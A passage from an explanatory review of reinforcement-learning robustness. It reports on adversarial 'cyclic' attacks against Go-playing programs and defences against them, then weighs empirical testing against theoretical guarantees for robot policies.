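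| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, continued from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversary that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one and would be no harder for a human player to defend against.

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 search steps, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games against the program from the nine rounds, and training the adversary further stopped helping. But the adversary whose training continued from the last round won 42%, even when the program used 16 times as many search steps. Someone who had tested only the first adversary could have concluded that the program was nearly safe at 4,096 steps.

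During the nine rounds, three of the adversaries had also done rather badly against the programs they were trained to beat, which made those programs look more robust than the others. The final adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in local optima.

### Tests or theorems

An engineer who has to deliver a robot has good reasons to prefer tests. A test applies to the network that will run on the machine, including its bugs, whereas most of the theorems above concern an idealised algorithm. A test on real hardware also includes effects that the designer forgot to model. RFQI's bound for Hopper is vacuous even with a million records, while 300 successful attempts of 20 seconds each take 100 minutes and bound the failure rate at 1%.

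The record of domain randomisation supports this view. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes the method's many successes in moving policies from simulation to real robots, and accepts an average-case objective where engineers know or can check that average performance carries over. For a warehouse robot that can be stopped and reset, 300 random trials on the real floor are probably more useful than any suboptimality bound yet proved for a neural network.

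The same paper calls average performance unacceptable where safety or regulation requires a policy to work in rare environments and nobody can test it sufficiently. Rarity alone can make testing impractical. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, or almost two years of continuous running at 20 seconds per episode. Testing is even harder when an opponent looks for weaknesses, because the conditions in deployment then depend on the policy. For example, KataGo's years of games against people poorly represented the play it would face once someone trained an adversary against it.

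A theorem can cover conditions that nobody has tested, but only if they lie in its uncertainty set, and choosing that set takes the same knowledge of the application as choosing a test distribution. Policy smoothing combines proof and testing by using a success rate measured in tests to derive a guarantee that also covers adversaries no search has found. No comparable method yet exists for changed dynamics when the policy is as large as those in the benchmarks.
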